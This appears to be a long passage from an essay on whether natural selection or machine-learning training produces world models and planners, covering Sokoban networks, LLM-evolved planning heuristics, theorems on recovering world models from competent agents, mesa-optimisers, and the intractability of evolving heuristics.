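DreamerV2 isn't a planner in the sense used here either, because it acts by applying its learned policy without simulating alternatives. It uses its world model during training, to imagine 15-step sequences and improve that policy. The model-free Sokoban network does more work when choosing an action than this "model-based" forager. The labels "model-free" and "model-based" describe how an agent learns, and a model-free agent can still end up with a world model (some theorems show that one can be recovered from a good enough policy).

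### Improving the estimate inside a planner

In these experiments, computing time affected the score only when the Sokoban agent wasted steps to get more of it. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) included computing time in the fitness function. They worked with a classical planner, a program that receives an exact description of the possible actions, a starting state and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal.

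The designers supplied the planner, and evolution could change only its heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. The planner always explores next from the state with the lowest estimate. FF, a widely used heuristic, solves a simplified version of the problem in which actions never undo earlier progress, and uses the number of actions in that solution as its estimate. A better estimate lets the planner explore fewer states, but usually takes longer to compute for each one.

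Large language models took the place of random mutation. In each of 320 rounds, one of three models received the code of an existing heuristic, along with some of the best so far, and rewrote it. Gestrin and Seipp kept the best program in each cell of a grid sorted by accuracy and speed, so that a fast, crude estimate didn't have to compete with a slow, careful one. They scored every candidate on 100 training problems. For a problem that it solved in t seconds, with a time limit of T, it received

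0.25 + 0.75 · (1 − log t / log T),

or the full 1 point if it took under a second. With a limit of 30 seconds, a solution in 5.5 seconds is worth about 0.62, and one at the last moment is worth 0.25. An estimate that halved the number of states but took three times as long to compute for each would therefore lose.

On 720 new problems from eight unfamiliar domains, the best evolved heuristic solved 368, compared with 352 for the best of 19 hand-written ones. This lead is modest and probably slightly overstated, because Gestrin and Seipp chose which evolved heuristics to highlight partly by their results on these same problems. They also ran each configuration only three times.

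The winning heuristic started as a "blind" one that gives almost no guidance and ended up as a version of FF with extra penalties for plans that change the same thing twice and for goals not yet reached. It also resets its memory between states in a way that takes less computation. Gestrin and Seipp think the language models had memorised FF, so the search did not rediscover it from scratch. It could get this far in 320 rounds only because its mutations drew on decades of other people's work.

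Rewarding speed also had a drawback. The evolved heuristic with the highest training score solved many test problems very quickly, but it ran out of memory on about half of the test set and solved only 306 problems.

Three of the nine runs that started from the blind heuristic beat every run that started from FF on the training problems, although others did worse. On the test problems, the best descendant of FF solved 352, as many as the best heuristic that people had written. It gives exactly the same estimates as FF, but it stops calculating as soon as it has reached every goal and clears only the memory it used.

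## What good performance forces an agent to represent

The Sokoban network acquired a world model although its training rewarded only finished levels. But this result covers only one kind of network on one kind of puzzle, and another network might perform as well without a world model. A more general argument would prove that any agent that performs well enough must have one. Several researchers have tried to prove selection theorems of this kind, which Wentworth has called for in his research programme.

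The best-known early attempt to show that good performance requires a model is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. It is usually summarized as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, where a regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a definite action instead of choosing at random. The "model" is just this list of responses, which can all be the same. Suppose that a limpet does best by clamping down on its rock in calm water, in surf and when a crab approaches. A limpet that always clamps down is then a perfect regulator, and by this definition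 it counts as a model of its surroundings even though it responds to every state in the same way.

### Bets on how often something happens

Richens and colleagues get a stronger conclusion by demanding more of the agent. Their world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a series of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then the living room, then the charger", or a choice between several such series. A goal's *depth* is its number of steps. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

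Their proof shows how to extract the transition probabilities from such an agent. Imagine a raven that drops nuts on a rock, where each drop has a 30% chance of cracking the nut. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the raven a goal it can meet in either of two ways: hop left and then drop ten nuts of which at most k crack, or hop right and then drop ten nuts of which more than k crack. The hop doesn't affect the nuts, but it commits the raven to one of these outcomes before it drops any.

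| k | Chance that at most k crack | Chance that more than k crack | Better hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A raven that always makes the better bet switches from right to left at k = 3. It would switch there only if the chance of a crack were between about 26% and 35%, so the experimenter can infer that range from its hops alone. With a hundred drops, a switch at k = 30 would narrow the range to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

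The choices of a less reliable raven give a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 40%, it could make the worse bet at k = 2, hopping left, and stay within that rate, because 38% is just over three fifths of 62%. It would still have to make the better bet at every other k.

Repeating this for every action and every pair of states gives an estimate of the whole transition function. With n tries per goal, the error in each probability is at most

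√( P·(1 − P) / (n·(1 − δ)) ).

Richens and colleagues state the bound in terms of depth, which is 2n + 1 for n tries. For a probability of 0.5, 100 tries and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.05. The probability can be estimated accurately even from an agent with a failure rate of 90%, if it keeps to that rate for long enough goals, since the bound is 0.16 for 100 tries and 0.016 for 10,000.

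This is a different kind of result from the coherence theorems. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, not that it satisfies any axioms of rationality, and the probabilities they recover are the true ones. By contrast, an observer can find a utility function for a twitching robot but can't learn anything about the robot's surroundings from it.

These results assume a very competent agent. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so with 100 tries per goal there are about 200,000 separate bets, and the agent must not fail badly at any of them. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world of this size, and at every depth the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked well on average, and the average error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

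Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that almost no agent can keep its failure rate under a fixed limit below 100% for goals of every depth. If a policy is deterministic, suboptimal and depends only on the current state and the goal, it will exceed any such limit on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to succeed at each of 500 steps is only 0.7% as likely to succeed at all of them. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds because it requires a limit only up to a fixed depth, but it covers fewer agents than the term "general agents" suggests.

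### Good on average

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) no longer requires the agent to do well at every goal. It also lets the agent randomise, hopping left with some probability and right otherwise. Nayebi judges the agent by its average regret over all the bets on all the transitions. Regret here is the proportion by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible.

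Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability 1/2 + m, where m is the *margin*, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w. Its regret on that bet is

w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

With a margin of 0.25, the better side wins 75% of the time and the worse side 25%, so always picking the worse side forfeits two thirds of the achievable success. An agent with low regret must therefore usually be right wherever the margin is large. It can choose freely when the bet is nearly a coin toss, but for a given transition only a few values of k make the bet that close. Nayebi treats bets with a margin below some cut-off γ as coin tosses, and shows that the mean error of the recovered probabilities is at most

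t/√n + δ̄/c, with t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ),

plus smaller terms that shrink in proportion to 1/n. Here δ̄ is the average regret, and n is again the number of tries, which Nayebi calls the depth. A cut-off of 0.25 makes t = 1.73 and c = 0.667. If the average regret is 0.05, the bound works out as follows.

| Depth | t/√n | δ̄/c | Bound on the mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
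| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.09 |

(The smaller terms add nearly 0.04 at depth 100 and almost nothing at depth 10,000.) Deeper goals reduce only t/√n, so the bound can't fall below 0.075 at any depth unless the agent's regret also falls.

A mean error of 0.09 is large compared with most of the probabilities being estimated. The probabilities of the states that could follow a given action add up to 1, so in a world with 20 states they average 0.05. Guessing zero for every transition would therefore give a mean error of 0.05, which is lower than the bound. Since c is always less than 1, the bound can be lower than the error from guessing zero only if the average regret is below 1 divided by the number of states.

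An agent without any model can do that well. Suppose each action in the 20-state world always has the same result. An agent that always bets on "at most k", and then wanders at random until it has made its tries, is right about the 19 out of 20 transitions that never happen. It loses nearly every bet on the rest, so its average regret is just under 0.05.

This agent is the limpet again. Nayebi's theorem is correct, but it implies a useful model only if regret is well below what a constant bet achieves. Richens and colleagues' condition does exclude the constant bettor, because it fails completely at some goals, but the same condition excludes the agents they trained themselves. A score that gave more weight to transitions that really happen would be a better compromise. (For worlds with hidden states, Nayebi explicitly rules out tests in which one answer is almost always right.)

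*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), from the research group Dovetail, also allows random choices but still requires the agent to do well at every goal. The failure rate then has to be below 50%, because an agent that tosses a coin for its hop always has at least half the best chance of success, and its hops reveal nothing. With a failure rate of 10%, 100 tries and a probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never randomises. Randomising therefore lets an agent know only slightly less about its world.

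Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the original proof, the goal "at most k cracks" covers a huge number of possible sequences. Cifuentes needs only a choice between two sequences, such as r cracks in a row and 100 failures in a row. If the chance of a crack is 30%, the run of cracks is the better bet until r reaches about 30. The value of r at which the better bet switches reveals the probability of a crack.

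This is a mathematical improvement, since the agent needs to be competent at far fewer kinds of goal, but it makes the argument about selection worse. Thirty cracks in a row and a hundred failures in a row each have a chance of less than one in a quadrillion. A raven that chose wrongly between them would leave as many offspring as one that chose correctly, and no genetic algorithm could run enough trials to tell the two ravens apart.

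### Hidden states and memory

Unlike the nut-dropping raven, which can see everything that matters, the bee in the meadow can't see which flowers are full. Cifuentes proves that the recovery still works when the agent can't tell which state it is in. It works even if every state looks the same and the agent can't know whether it has succeeded, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its hop, the agent can move at random and will eventually make all its tries by accident, so it only has to know which total is more likely.

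Cifuentes acknowledges the odd consequence that an agent can be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions if its goals refer to what it observes and every state looks the same. The result may also fail if a slow success is worth less than a quick one, as it is for any animal that can starve.

Nayebi's treatment of hidden states is more useful for animals because it refers only to what an agent could observe. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may follow, and the agent bets on whether the event will happen. For the digital brains that had to catch falling blocks, the same sensor reading can come from a block drifting left or one drifting right. Suppose the block has a 90% chance of ending up on the left after one history, and a 10% chance after another with the same current reading. A brain whose memory is identical in the two cases has to bet the same way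 in both. Whether it bets left, bets right or tosses a coin, its regret over the two cases averages 0.44.

More generally, the average regret is at least q·c/2. Here q is the share of tests in which the agent's memory does not distinguish two histories that call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. In the example, γ is 0.4 and c is 0.89, so an agent with an average regret of 0.01 can fail to distinguish such histories in at most about 2% of tests.

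This theorem is the best support so far for the claim that selection produces something like a belief state, but the memory it requires can be very crude, because it only has to separate histories that call for different bets. The theorem counts as "memory" anything that depends on the agent's past and influences its choice, so the fat reserves of Higginson and colleagues' birds would count.

The memory also doesn't have to record degrees of confidence. Nayebi describes two worlds, one where a hidden fact has, say, a 60% chance of being true and another where it has a 90% chance. The best choice on every even-money bet is the same in both worlds, so a perfect bettor can treat them alike.

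Varying the alternative changes this. Suppose the agent can bet on the event or take a lottery with a known chance of winning, and the experimenter repeats the offer with K evenly spaced chances. The agent should switch from the event to the lottery when the lottery's chance overtakes the event's. Nayebi shows that the mean squared error of the recovered probability is then at most

2·δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

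With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15. With one lottery, it could be 0.5 even for an agent that never chooses wrongly. Selection should therefore favour graded information about an uncertain option when an animal must often compare that option with alternatives of different quality. A bee faces this problem if it must decide whether to leave an unfamiliar patch for any of several known ones. The digital brains that had to distinguish a signal from noise never faced such a choice.

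In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik and colleagues trained networks with memory on families of prediction and bandit problems. (In a bandit problem, an agent learns by trial which of several options gives the most reward, much as the bee does with its two colours.) The hidden probabilities differed from one problem to the next, so the networks had to work them out each time. After training, they behaved almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian for each family. Their internal states also matched the ideal Bayesian's closely enough that each system could approximately simulate the other.

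Nayebi's theorems help explain such a match. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither memory makes distinctions that the tests don't require, then both memories must sort histories into the same groups and can differ only in how they label them. Real networks may well make unnecessary distinctions, so the theorem is a reason to expect some resemblance, but not an exact match. As with the posterior that McGregor and colleagues decoded from evolved chemicals, the resemblance is in the information the networks keep, and it doesn't show that they apply Bayes' rule.

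### Only what the score depends on

All these arguments apply only to goals with more than one step. Suppose the raven only ever has to crack one nut and can choose between two rocks. It needs to know which rock is better, but its best choice is the same whether the rocks work 80% and 70% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that perfect performance at every one-step goal puts no limit on what the transition probabilities could be. A bee that considers only its next visit can choose that visit optimally and still have no world model for anyone to recover.

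With longer goals, an agent has to be right only about the transitions its success depends on. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent bets well on a particular transition, its implied probability for that transition is accurate, though this doesn't show that its probabilities for other transitions are. For a failure rate of 1%, a probability of 0.5 and 100 tries, the error is at most 0.008, several times tighter than Richens and colleagues' bound. The procedure for finding which transitions an agent gets right compares its probabilities with the true ones, so it can audit an agent only in a known world.

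Lu and colleagues tried the audit on an agent in a simulated maze with 625 states. The agent planned its routes with a model it had learned from limited experience, and the open question was where that model was accurate. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the audit, the agent took nearly optimal routes to fetch the key and open the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The predictive network that Freeman, Metz and Ha trained was also accurate only in places, for a similar reason.

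An agent that makes every bet in this section perfectly still need not know whether a nut that cracked on the left rock would also have cracked on the right one. Nayebi shows that the transition probabilities don't settle this, because two worlds can have the same probabilities and different answers. In one world, half the nuts are weak and crack on either rock, and the rest crack on neither. In the other, each nut cracks on exactly one of the two rocks, with half of them cracking on each.

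### Recoverable and explicit models

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities with a known error. They say their theorem proves that such a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their recipe uses only the agent's choices, from which an experimenter calculates the probabilities. A raven that had stored an answer for each of the 200,000 bets would therefore pass the test as well as one that worked the answers out.

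Storing the answers would take far more memory than storing the transition function, though. In the 20-state world, the bets require about 200,000 first moves, while the transition function has only 2,000 probabilities. An agent with limited memory and this many goals has good reason to store the probabilities and derive its answers from them. It could also store, for each transition, the single value of k at which its bet should change. Those values would amount to a world model, much as the bee's estimate and counter amount to a compressed posterior. The case for explicit models is therefore strongest when the theorems are combined with a tight agent budget, because the theorems alone allow a table of stored answers and memory limits rule it out.

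An experimenter could distinguish the two kinds of raven by replacing the rock with a harder one and letting the raven drop a few nuts. A raven that stored the chance of a crack would have to revise only that number, and all its bets on that rock would shift together, while a raven with a table would have to correct its answers separately. Theorems about behaviour cannot replace this kind of evidence, which Bush and colleagues also got by altering the Sokoban network's internal plan.

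The theorems also imply little about planning. As Cifuentes points out, a raven with no deadline can wander at random after the hop, so only the decision at the start needs any thought. That decision takes some knowledge of how often nuts crack and some arithmetic. It doesn't require the raven to compare sequences of actions, so a long goal is not evidence of a long planning horizon.

### Which organisms face many goals

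Most animals have a few goals that recur in every generation, such as finding food, escaping and mating. A raven's survival and reproduction don't depend on 200,000 different bets. *E. coli* needs to move towards attractive chemicals and away from harmful ones, and it can do so without predicting where any particular tumble will take it. The theorems require such an organism to represent almost nothing.

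Richens and colleagues speculate that some animals do meet their conditions. If failure may be fatal, an animal has to succeed at a new task on its first attempt, which it can do reliably only if it already knows how the world works. World models, and the abilities that depend on them, could then have evolved without the social complexity or unpredictable food supply proposed in other theories. But danger doesn't make goals varied. A fish that can die in its first encounter with a predator can inherit an escape reflex, because predators attacked its ancestors in much the same way. The argument therefore requires tasks that are both dangerous and too varied for animals to have evolved a specific response to each.

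Finding the way around a home range is a better candidate. An animal that uses 20 places has 380 combinations of start and destination, and it can't inherit the routes if every generation grows up somewhere different. If it also has to arrive quickly, it can't rely on wandering. Mice faced a similar family of goals in Pereira and colleagues' experiment, where they found their way between random starts and destinations in a complex maze. People probably come closest to the agents in the theorems, because they can set each other new goals in words.

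For other animals, changing surroundings may matter more than changing goals. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, this takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a fixed environment. Many animals are also closer to this case. A bird that only wants food, but must find it in forests that differ from year to year, may be under more pressure to learn how its world works than a bird with many goals and a territory that never changes.

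## What a limited search can find and a limited agent can run

A raven that stores 2,000 transition probabilities instead of 200,000 answers saves memory, but it has to work out each answer when it needs one. Planning involves the same trade-off. If the raven can go left, right or straight ahead at each step, it has to compare 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of moves to look ten steps ahead. A stored policy avoids these comparisons but needs an entry for every situation. If the raven perceives 20 features, each present or absent, there are about a million situations, and a table with two bits per entry takes up about 2 million bits, while the planner's program and world model might take only 5,000.

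Suppose a hawk is coming and the bird has time to compare only 1,000 sequences. With three options at each step, it can look at most six steps ahead, because there are 3⁶ = 729 sequences of six steps and 3⁷ = 2,187 of seven. A bird that computed twice as fast would still be limited to six steps, and it would have to be about 59 times as fast to look ten steps ahead.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) describes a formal exchange rate between length and speed, the *Kt cost* of a program:

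Kt cost = length in bits + log₂(running time).

If comparing one sequence takes one unit of time, the ten-step planner has a Kt of about 5,016, against about 2 million for the table. The gap is this large because doubling the planner's running time adds only one bit. This small penalty for running time suits a search through programs better than it suits a bird, because a short program is useless to the bird if it finishes after the hawk arrives.

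In phase i, the related search procedure FAST runs every program of up to i bits, and a program of length l gets 2^(i−l) steps. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps therefore finishes in phase 30. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so FAST would never reach the 5,000-bit planner. Natural selection can find much longer programs than FAST can, but only by building on shorter ones that already do something useful.

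### When selection produces a planner

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) asks when a selection process would produce a *mesa-optimiser*, an agent that itself searches for good actions. One example is a planner that compares sequences of moves by how much food they bring. Noughts and crosses doesn't need a mesa-optimiser, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Chess and Go are more likely to need one, because they have too many positions for an agent to store a response to each.

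Their argument counts *optimisation power* in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Picking one sequence out of 1,000 takes about ten bits. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, and the selection process can supply P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on building an agent that can supply x bits for itself in any situation. It divides the rest among the N situations, so each situation gets

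(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The selection process has to divide its work among all the situations, while the agent can put all its effort into the one it faces. As an example, the table gives the bits per situation when P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of situation | Stored policy only | Best mix, agent limited to 10 bits | Best mix, no limit on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 505 | 505 |
| 200 | 50 | 59.5 | 100 |
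| 2,000 | 5 | 15 | 100 |

The agent's own search hardly matters when there are 20 kinds of situation, but it supplies most of the total search when there are 2,000, even if the agent can compare only about 1,000 sequences. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this is why plants, whose responses evolution had to tune directly, have simple policies, while animals with nervous systems can have complex ones.

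They call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. "Keep an obstacle between you and the predator" may work in thousands of layouts, which would count as one kind of situation. The model also treats the agent's bits as equal to those of the selection process. But an agent chooses actions using its own world model, which can be wrong. Sorg and colleagues' birds with faulty models found very few worms, even though they planned without limit.

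Pressure for short programs could produce a planner even in a single environment. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a selection process that favours short programs and tests them on one long maze. With three choices at each of 200 turns, a list of the correct turns takes about 317 bits. If a program that can search any maze is shorter than that, the process will favour it over the list. But the rule "keep your left hand on the wall" is even shorter, and it gets through many mazes without planning. Because the process favours short rules of any kind, it could select this one instead of a planner.

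A genome is far too small to list every connection in a large brain, so it must encode the brain in compressed form. Gradient training sets each connection directly, so there is less need for compression. A short description can specify a planner, but it can also specify a delta rule that fills a large table of learned values during an animal's life. Small genomes therefore favour learning at least as clearly as planning.

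A penalty on running time instead favours an agent whose selection process has done the computation in advance and stored the results. Hubinger and colleagues offer a "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem nor the one that finishes in the fewest steps is ever a mesa-optimiser. Memory weakens the effect of this penalty, because an agent that saves intermediate results can spread a computation over several moves, as the Sokoban networks do with their plans.

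A time penalty also makes the planners that do arise more likely to pursue substitute goals. A child who cared only about reproducing would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later, a computation that a child who dislikes pain can skip.

Mutation and gradient training make small changes, so they can reach a planner only if performance mostly improves along the way. Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of a search procedure may have to be in place before it helps at all. The digital brains that had to assemble a counter from logic gates seem to have faced this obstacle, even though a counter is much simpler than a planner.

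Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a precise general definition of an optimiser, which makes their expectations hard to test. The Sokoban networks had memory, enough capacity and varied levels to train on, and they learned to plan, much as the argument implies. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the networks assign a value to each of several plans, so whether they count as mesa-optimisers depends on the definition.

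### Problems without a fast general method

Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* if no method can solve every case of it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem with 60 parts, a method that takes n² steps needs 3,600, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs over 10¹⁸. At 1,000 steps a second, the first finishes in under four seconds and the second in over 36 million years. The usual evidence of intractability is a proof that the problem is *NP-hard*, which means a fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

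Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby extended the result to approximate inference in 1993. A probability distribution over 60 yes-or-no facts has 2⁶⁰ entries. A *belief network* shortens the description by recording only which facts depend directly on which others, but calculating a posterior from it can still require summing over a huge number of combinations. According to *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019), psychologists who favour heuristics have used these proofs to argue against Bayesian accounts of the mind.

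Explicit Bayesians can avoid the problem if their worlds are simple enough. Higginson and colleagues' forager distinguishes two conditions, and the Kalman filter relies on beliefs that stay Gaussian. Inference is quick in cases like these, but a method that works for them won't work for every network of beliefs.

Maximising expected utility is intractable in general too. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examine three kinds of mind that researchers have proposed as alternatives:

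- An *adaptive toolbox* is a set of heuristics, together with a simple rule for choosing among them.
- A *massively modular* mind consists entirely of specialised mechanisms, each of which ignores most of the available information.
- A *resource-rational* mind makes the best trade-off between the quality of its decisions and the computation they take.

All three make decisions quickly by definition. Their supporters say that evolution found the right heuristics or modules, and Rich and colleagues ask how hard it would be to find them.

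### Finding a good set of heuristics

In the adaptation problem that they define, there is a set S of situations, and a fixed perception function p turns each situation s into a string of bits. A candidate mind C responds to this string with one or more actions. An evaluation function m scores the result from 0 to 1. The task is to find a C of the required kind that satisfies

(1/|S|) · Σₛ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v_min and cost(C) ≤ d_max.

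A mind's average score must reach a minimum, and the resources it uses must stay within a limit. Every kind of mind except the resource-rational one is counted as using none. A toolbox may use only k of the n bits. A modular mind may use more in total, but each module is limited to k, and there can be at most a third as many modules as situations. Without the limit on their number, the modules could amount to a lookup table.

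Rich and colleagues prove that the problem is intractable for all three kinds by a *reduction* from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, a known NP-hard problem. In exact cover, the task is to decide whether some of the triples in a given collection together include every item exactly once. Rich and colleagues show how to translate any case of exact cover quickly into a case of the adaptation problem, so a fast method for adaptation would also give a fast method for exact cover.

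A bird can illustrate the idea, though this construction is simpler than a full proof for all three kinds of mind. The bird should flee from nine dangers and stay put when there is no danger. It has six possible cues, each present in three of the dangers and absent when the bird is safe.

| Cue | Dangers in which it is present |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 |
| C | 2, 3, 6 |
| D | 4, 5, 7 |
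| E | 6, 8, 9 |
| F | 3, 8, 9 |

Suppose the bird can attend to only three cues. If a danger has none of those cues, the bird can't tell it from safety and must get one of the two wrong. To always be right, the bird needs three cues that together cover all nine dangers. Each cue covers three dangers, so no two of the chosen cues can share a danger. The right cues are therefore A, D and E, which form an exact cover.

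A bird that attends to B, C and F misses only danger 7. Replacing any one of those cues does not improve its score, and it has to replace all three to get a perfect score. There are only 20 possible sets of three cues here, but a bird that can use 20 out of 60 cues has about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible sets.

If the bird could attend to all six cues, no search would be needed, because "flee if any cue is present" is always right. The search is hard because the bird can't attend to them all. Finding a good strategy for a more limited agent can therefore take more search.

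The general utility maximiser avoids this difficulty. Its program lists the available actions, evaluates each and takes the best. Rich and colleagues prove that a selection process can specify this program quickly, because its description is short and the same in every environment. They conclude that a mind can be easy to evolve even if it faces an intractable problem at every decision, and that minds which decide quickly can be intractable to evolve.

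### Running time, worst cases and luck

The comparison favours the utility maximiser because it ignores how long the maximiser spends computing. To look 30 steps ahead, the bird with three moves per step would have to compare about 2 × 10¹⁴ sequences. At a million per second, that would take six and a half years, far longer than the bird could survive without eating. Rich and colleagues say their result shows only that the three alternatives have no proven advantage in tractability. They don't claim that utility maximisers evolved, and they say that something else could have prevented it.

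The short program also leaves out much of what the bird needs. To evaluate an action, the bird has to know what the action leads to and how good that outcome is. Rich and colleagues' formal problem supplies the evaluation function, but a lineage would have to evolve that function or a way of learning it. Evolving either could be as hard as finding the right heuristics.

A more general objection is that intractability concerns worst cases: no fast method works in every possible environment, but each lineage evolved in only one series of environments. Rich and colleagues (2019) accept that the bad cases may never arise in practice, but reply that a theory should then specify which features of real environments rule them out. They also prove that two obvious candidates aren't enough. Finding a good toolbox remains intractable even when one is guaranteed to exist, and even when the old toolbox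 was good and the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time. If each small readjustment were easy, one could solve any hard environment by building it up piece by piece and readjusting the toolbox after each addition.

They also reply to the suggestion that evolution, being random, may have been lucky. On standard assumptions, randomised searches face the same limits. Luck is also a poor explanation for a process that would have to succeed again after every change, as it would be for a coin landing tails a hundred times in a row.

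Their answer to a third objection, that evolution doesn't need to find excellent solutions, is less convincing. They prove that the toolbox problem is hard for any fixed success rate above zero. But if a bird has four possible actions and at least one is satisfactory in every situation, then one of the four must be satisfactory in at least a quarter of situations. A bird that always took that action would reach 25% without a toolbox. The problem can therefore be hard at such low success rates only if the bird has many more actions or if many situations have no satisfactory action. Selection also doesn't require any fixed success rate, since a mediocre toolbox will spread if its rivals are worse.

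Rich and colleagues doubt that evolution designed every part of cognition to be fast. They think it more plausible that evolution did part of the design and left minds able to configure their own strategies, in a world "friendly" enough to make both tasks manageable.

### Simulated toolboxes

Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues (2015), in *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?*, report preliminary simulations in which evolution produced toolboxes of heuristics that were good enough for survival but not for reliably good decisions. Wellner (2015), in *The Plausibility of Evolving an Adaptive Toolbox*, a bachelor's thesis from the same group, gives details of such simulations. They used ten yes-or-no cues and 50 actions, one of which was correct in each situation. A random toolbox of five heuristics determined the correct actions, so a perfect solution always existed.

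In populations of a constant size of 1,000, the best toolbox's accuracy soon rose from about 25% to between 65% and 78%. Progress then slowed greatly, and no toolbox came close to 100%. In populations that could grow or die out, the best toolboxes mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Wellner concludes that evolution alone is unlikely to produce an adaptive toolbox.

The settings may explain much of this. Each cue in a toolbox had an 11% chance of mutating each generation, so only about 3% of the offspring of a perfect toolbox with the world's dimensions would have inherited it unchanged. In the growing populations, a toolbox that was right only 14% of the time left enough offspring to replace itself. Wellner also stopped those runs once the population reached 1,200, just as it began to thrive.

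The constant-size populations are evidence that a friendly world helps populations evolve accurate toolboxes sooner. Wellner cites a theoretical estimate that evolving a single toolbox that was right half the time would take two million generations, but these populations passed that accuracy within about a hundred. Their world was itself a small toolbox, so a partly correct copy of it already earned part of the score.

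### What selection can learn from a total score

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a more general theory of which mechanisms can evolve in realistic populations and times. In this theory, an ideal function gives the best response to each condition an organism might meet. The organism's current function produces a limited pool of mutants. Selection estimates how well each mutant agrees with the ideal over many conditions, then picks one that does better than the current function or, if there is none, one that does about as well. A class of ideal functions is *evolvable* if this process can get as close as one likes to any function in the class, from any starting point, while the number of generations, the pool size and the number of conditions sampled grow only polynomially.

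Selection depends only on an animal's total score, not on which of its decisions were good. To see what difference this makes, suppose that a berry can have up to 20 features, each present half the time and independent of the others, and that only three affect whether it is edible. In one world, a berry is edible if it has all three, and in the other, if it has an odd number of them. For each world, the table shows how often a rule is right if it has the correct form but uses only some of the three features.

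| Features the rule uses | Edible with all three | Edible with an odd number |
|---|---|---|
| None (always eat) | 12.5% | 50% |
| One | 62.5% | 50% |
| Two | 87.5% | 50% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

In the first world, each correct feature raises the score, so selection can add them one by one. Never eating also scores 87.5%, though, so a population that could express that rule might get stuck there. In the second, every odd-number rule except the right one scores exactly 50%, even a rule with two of the right features. There are about a million such rules for 20 features. Valiant proves that rules of the first kind are evolvable when all combinations of features are equally common, and that rules of the second kind are not.

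An animal that remembered individual berries could solve the second problem easily. Each berry gives one equation about which features matter, and about 25 berries would usually be enough to find the answer. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) notes that a learner with random examples can imitate any evolutionary process in Valiant's model. The odd-number rule shows that evolution cannot imitate every such learner. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that selection can evolve exactly what a learner could find by asking only how closely its guesses correlate with the ideal function.

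The failures in this model are more informative about nature than the successes, because the model is generous about mutation. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013) points out that mutation may be any efficient randomised program, which could make far cleverer changes than copying errors in DNA. The failures don't rule out the evolution of an animal that solves such problems, because evolution might produce a general learner that finds the rule from its own experience. A learner is a different function, with past berries among its inputs, and its evolvability is a separate question.

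Even a path of steady improvement may be too long. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) studies how long a population takes to reach a *local peak*, a genotype that no single mutation can improve. In a standard model with n genes, where each gene's effect depends on two others, every uphill path from some starting points to a peak is exponentially long. Other landscapes have only one peak, which can be reached from anywhere by an uphill path of fewer than n mutations. Selection can still take a vastly longer route there, because it follows whichever improvements happen to arise.

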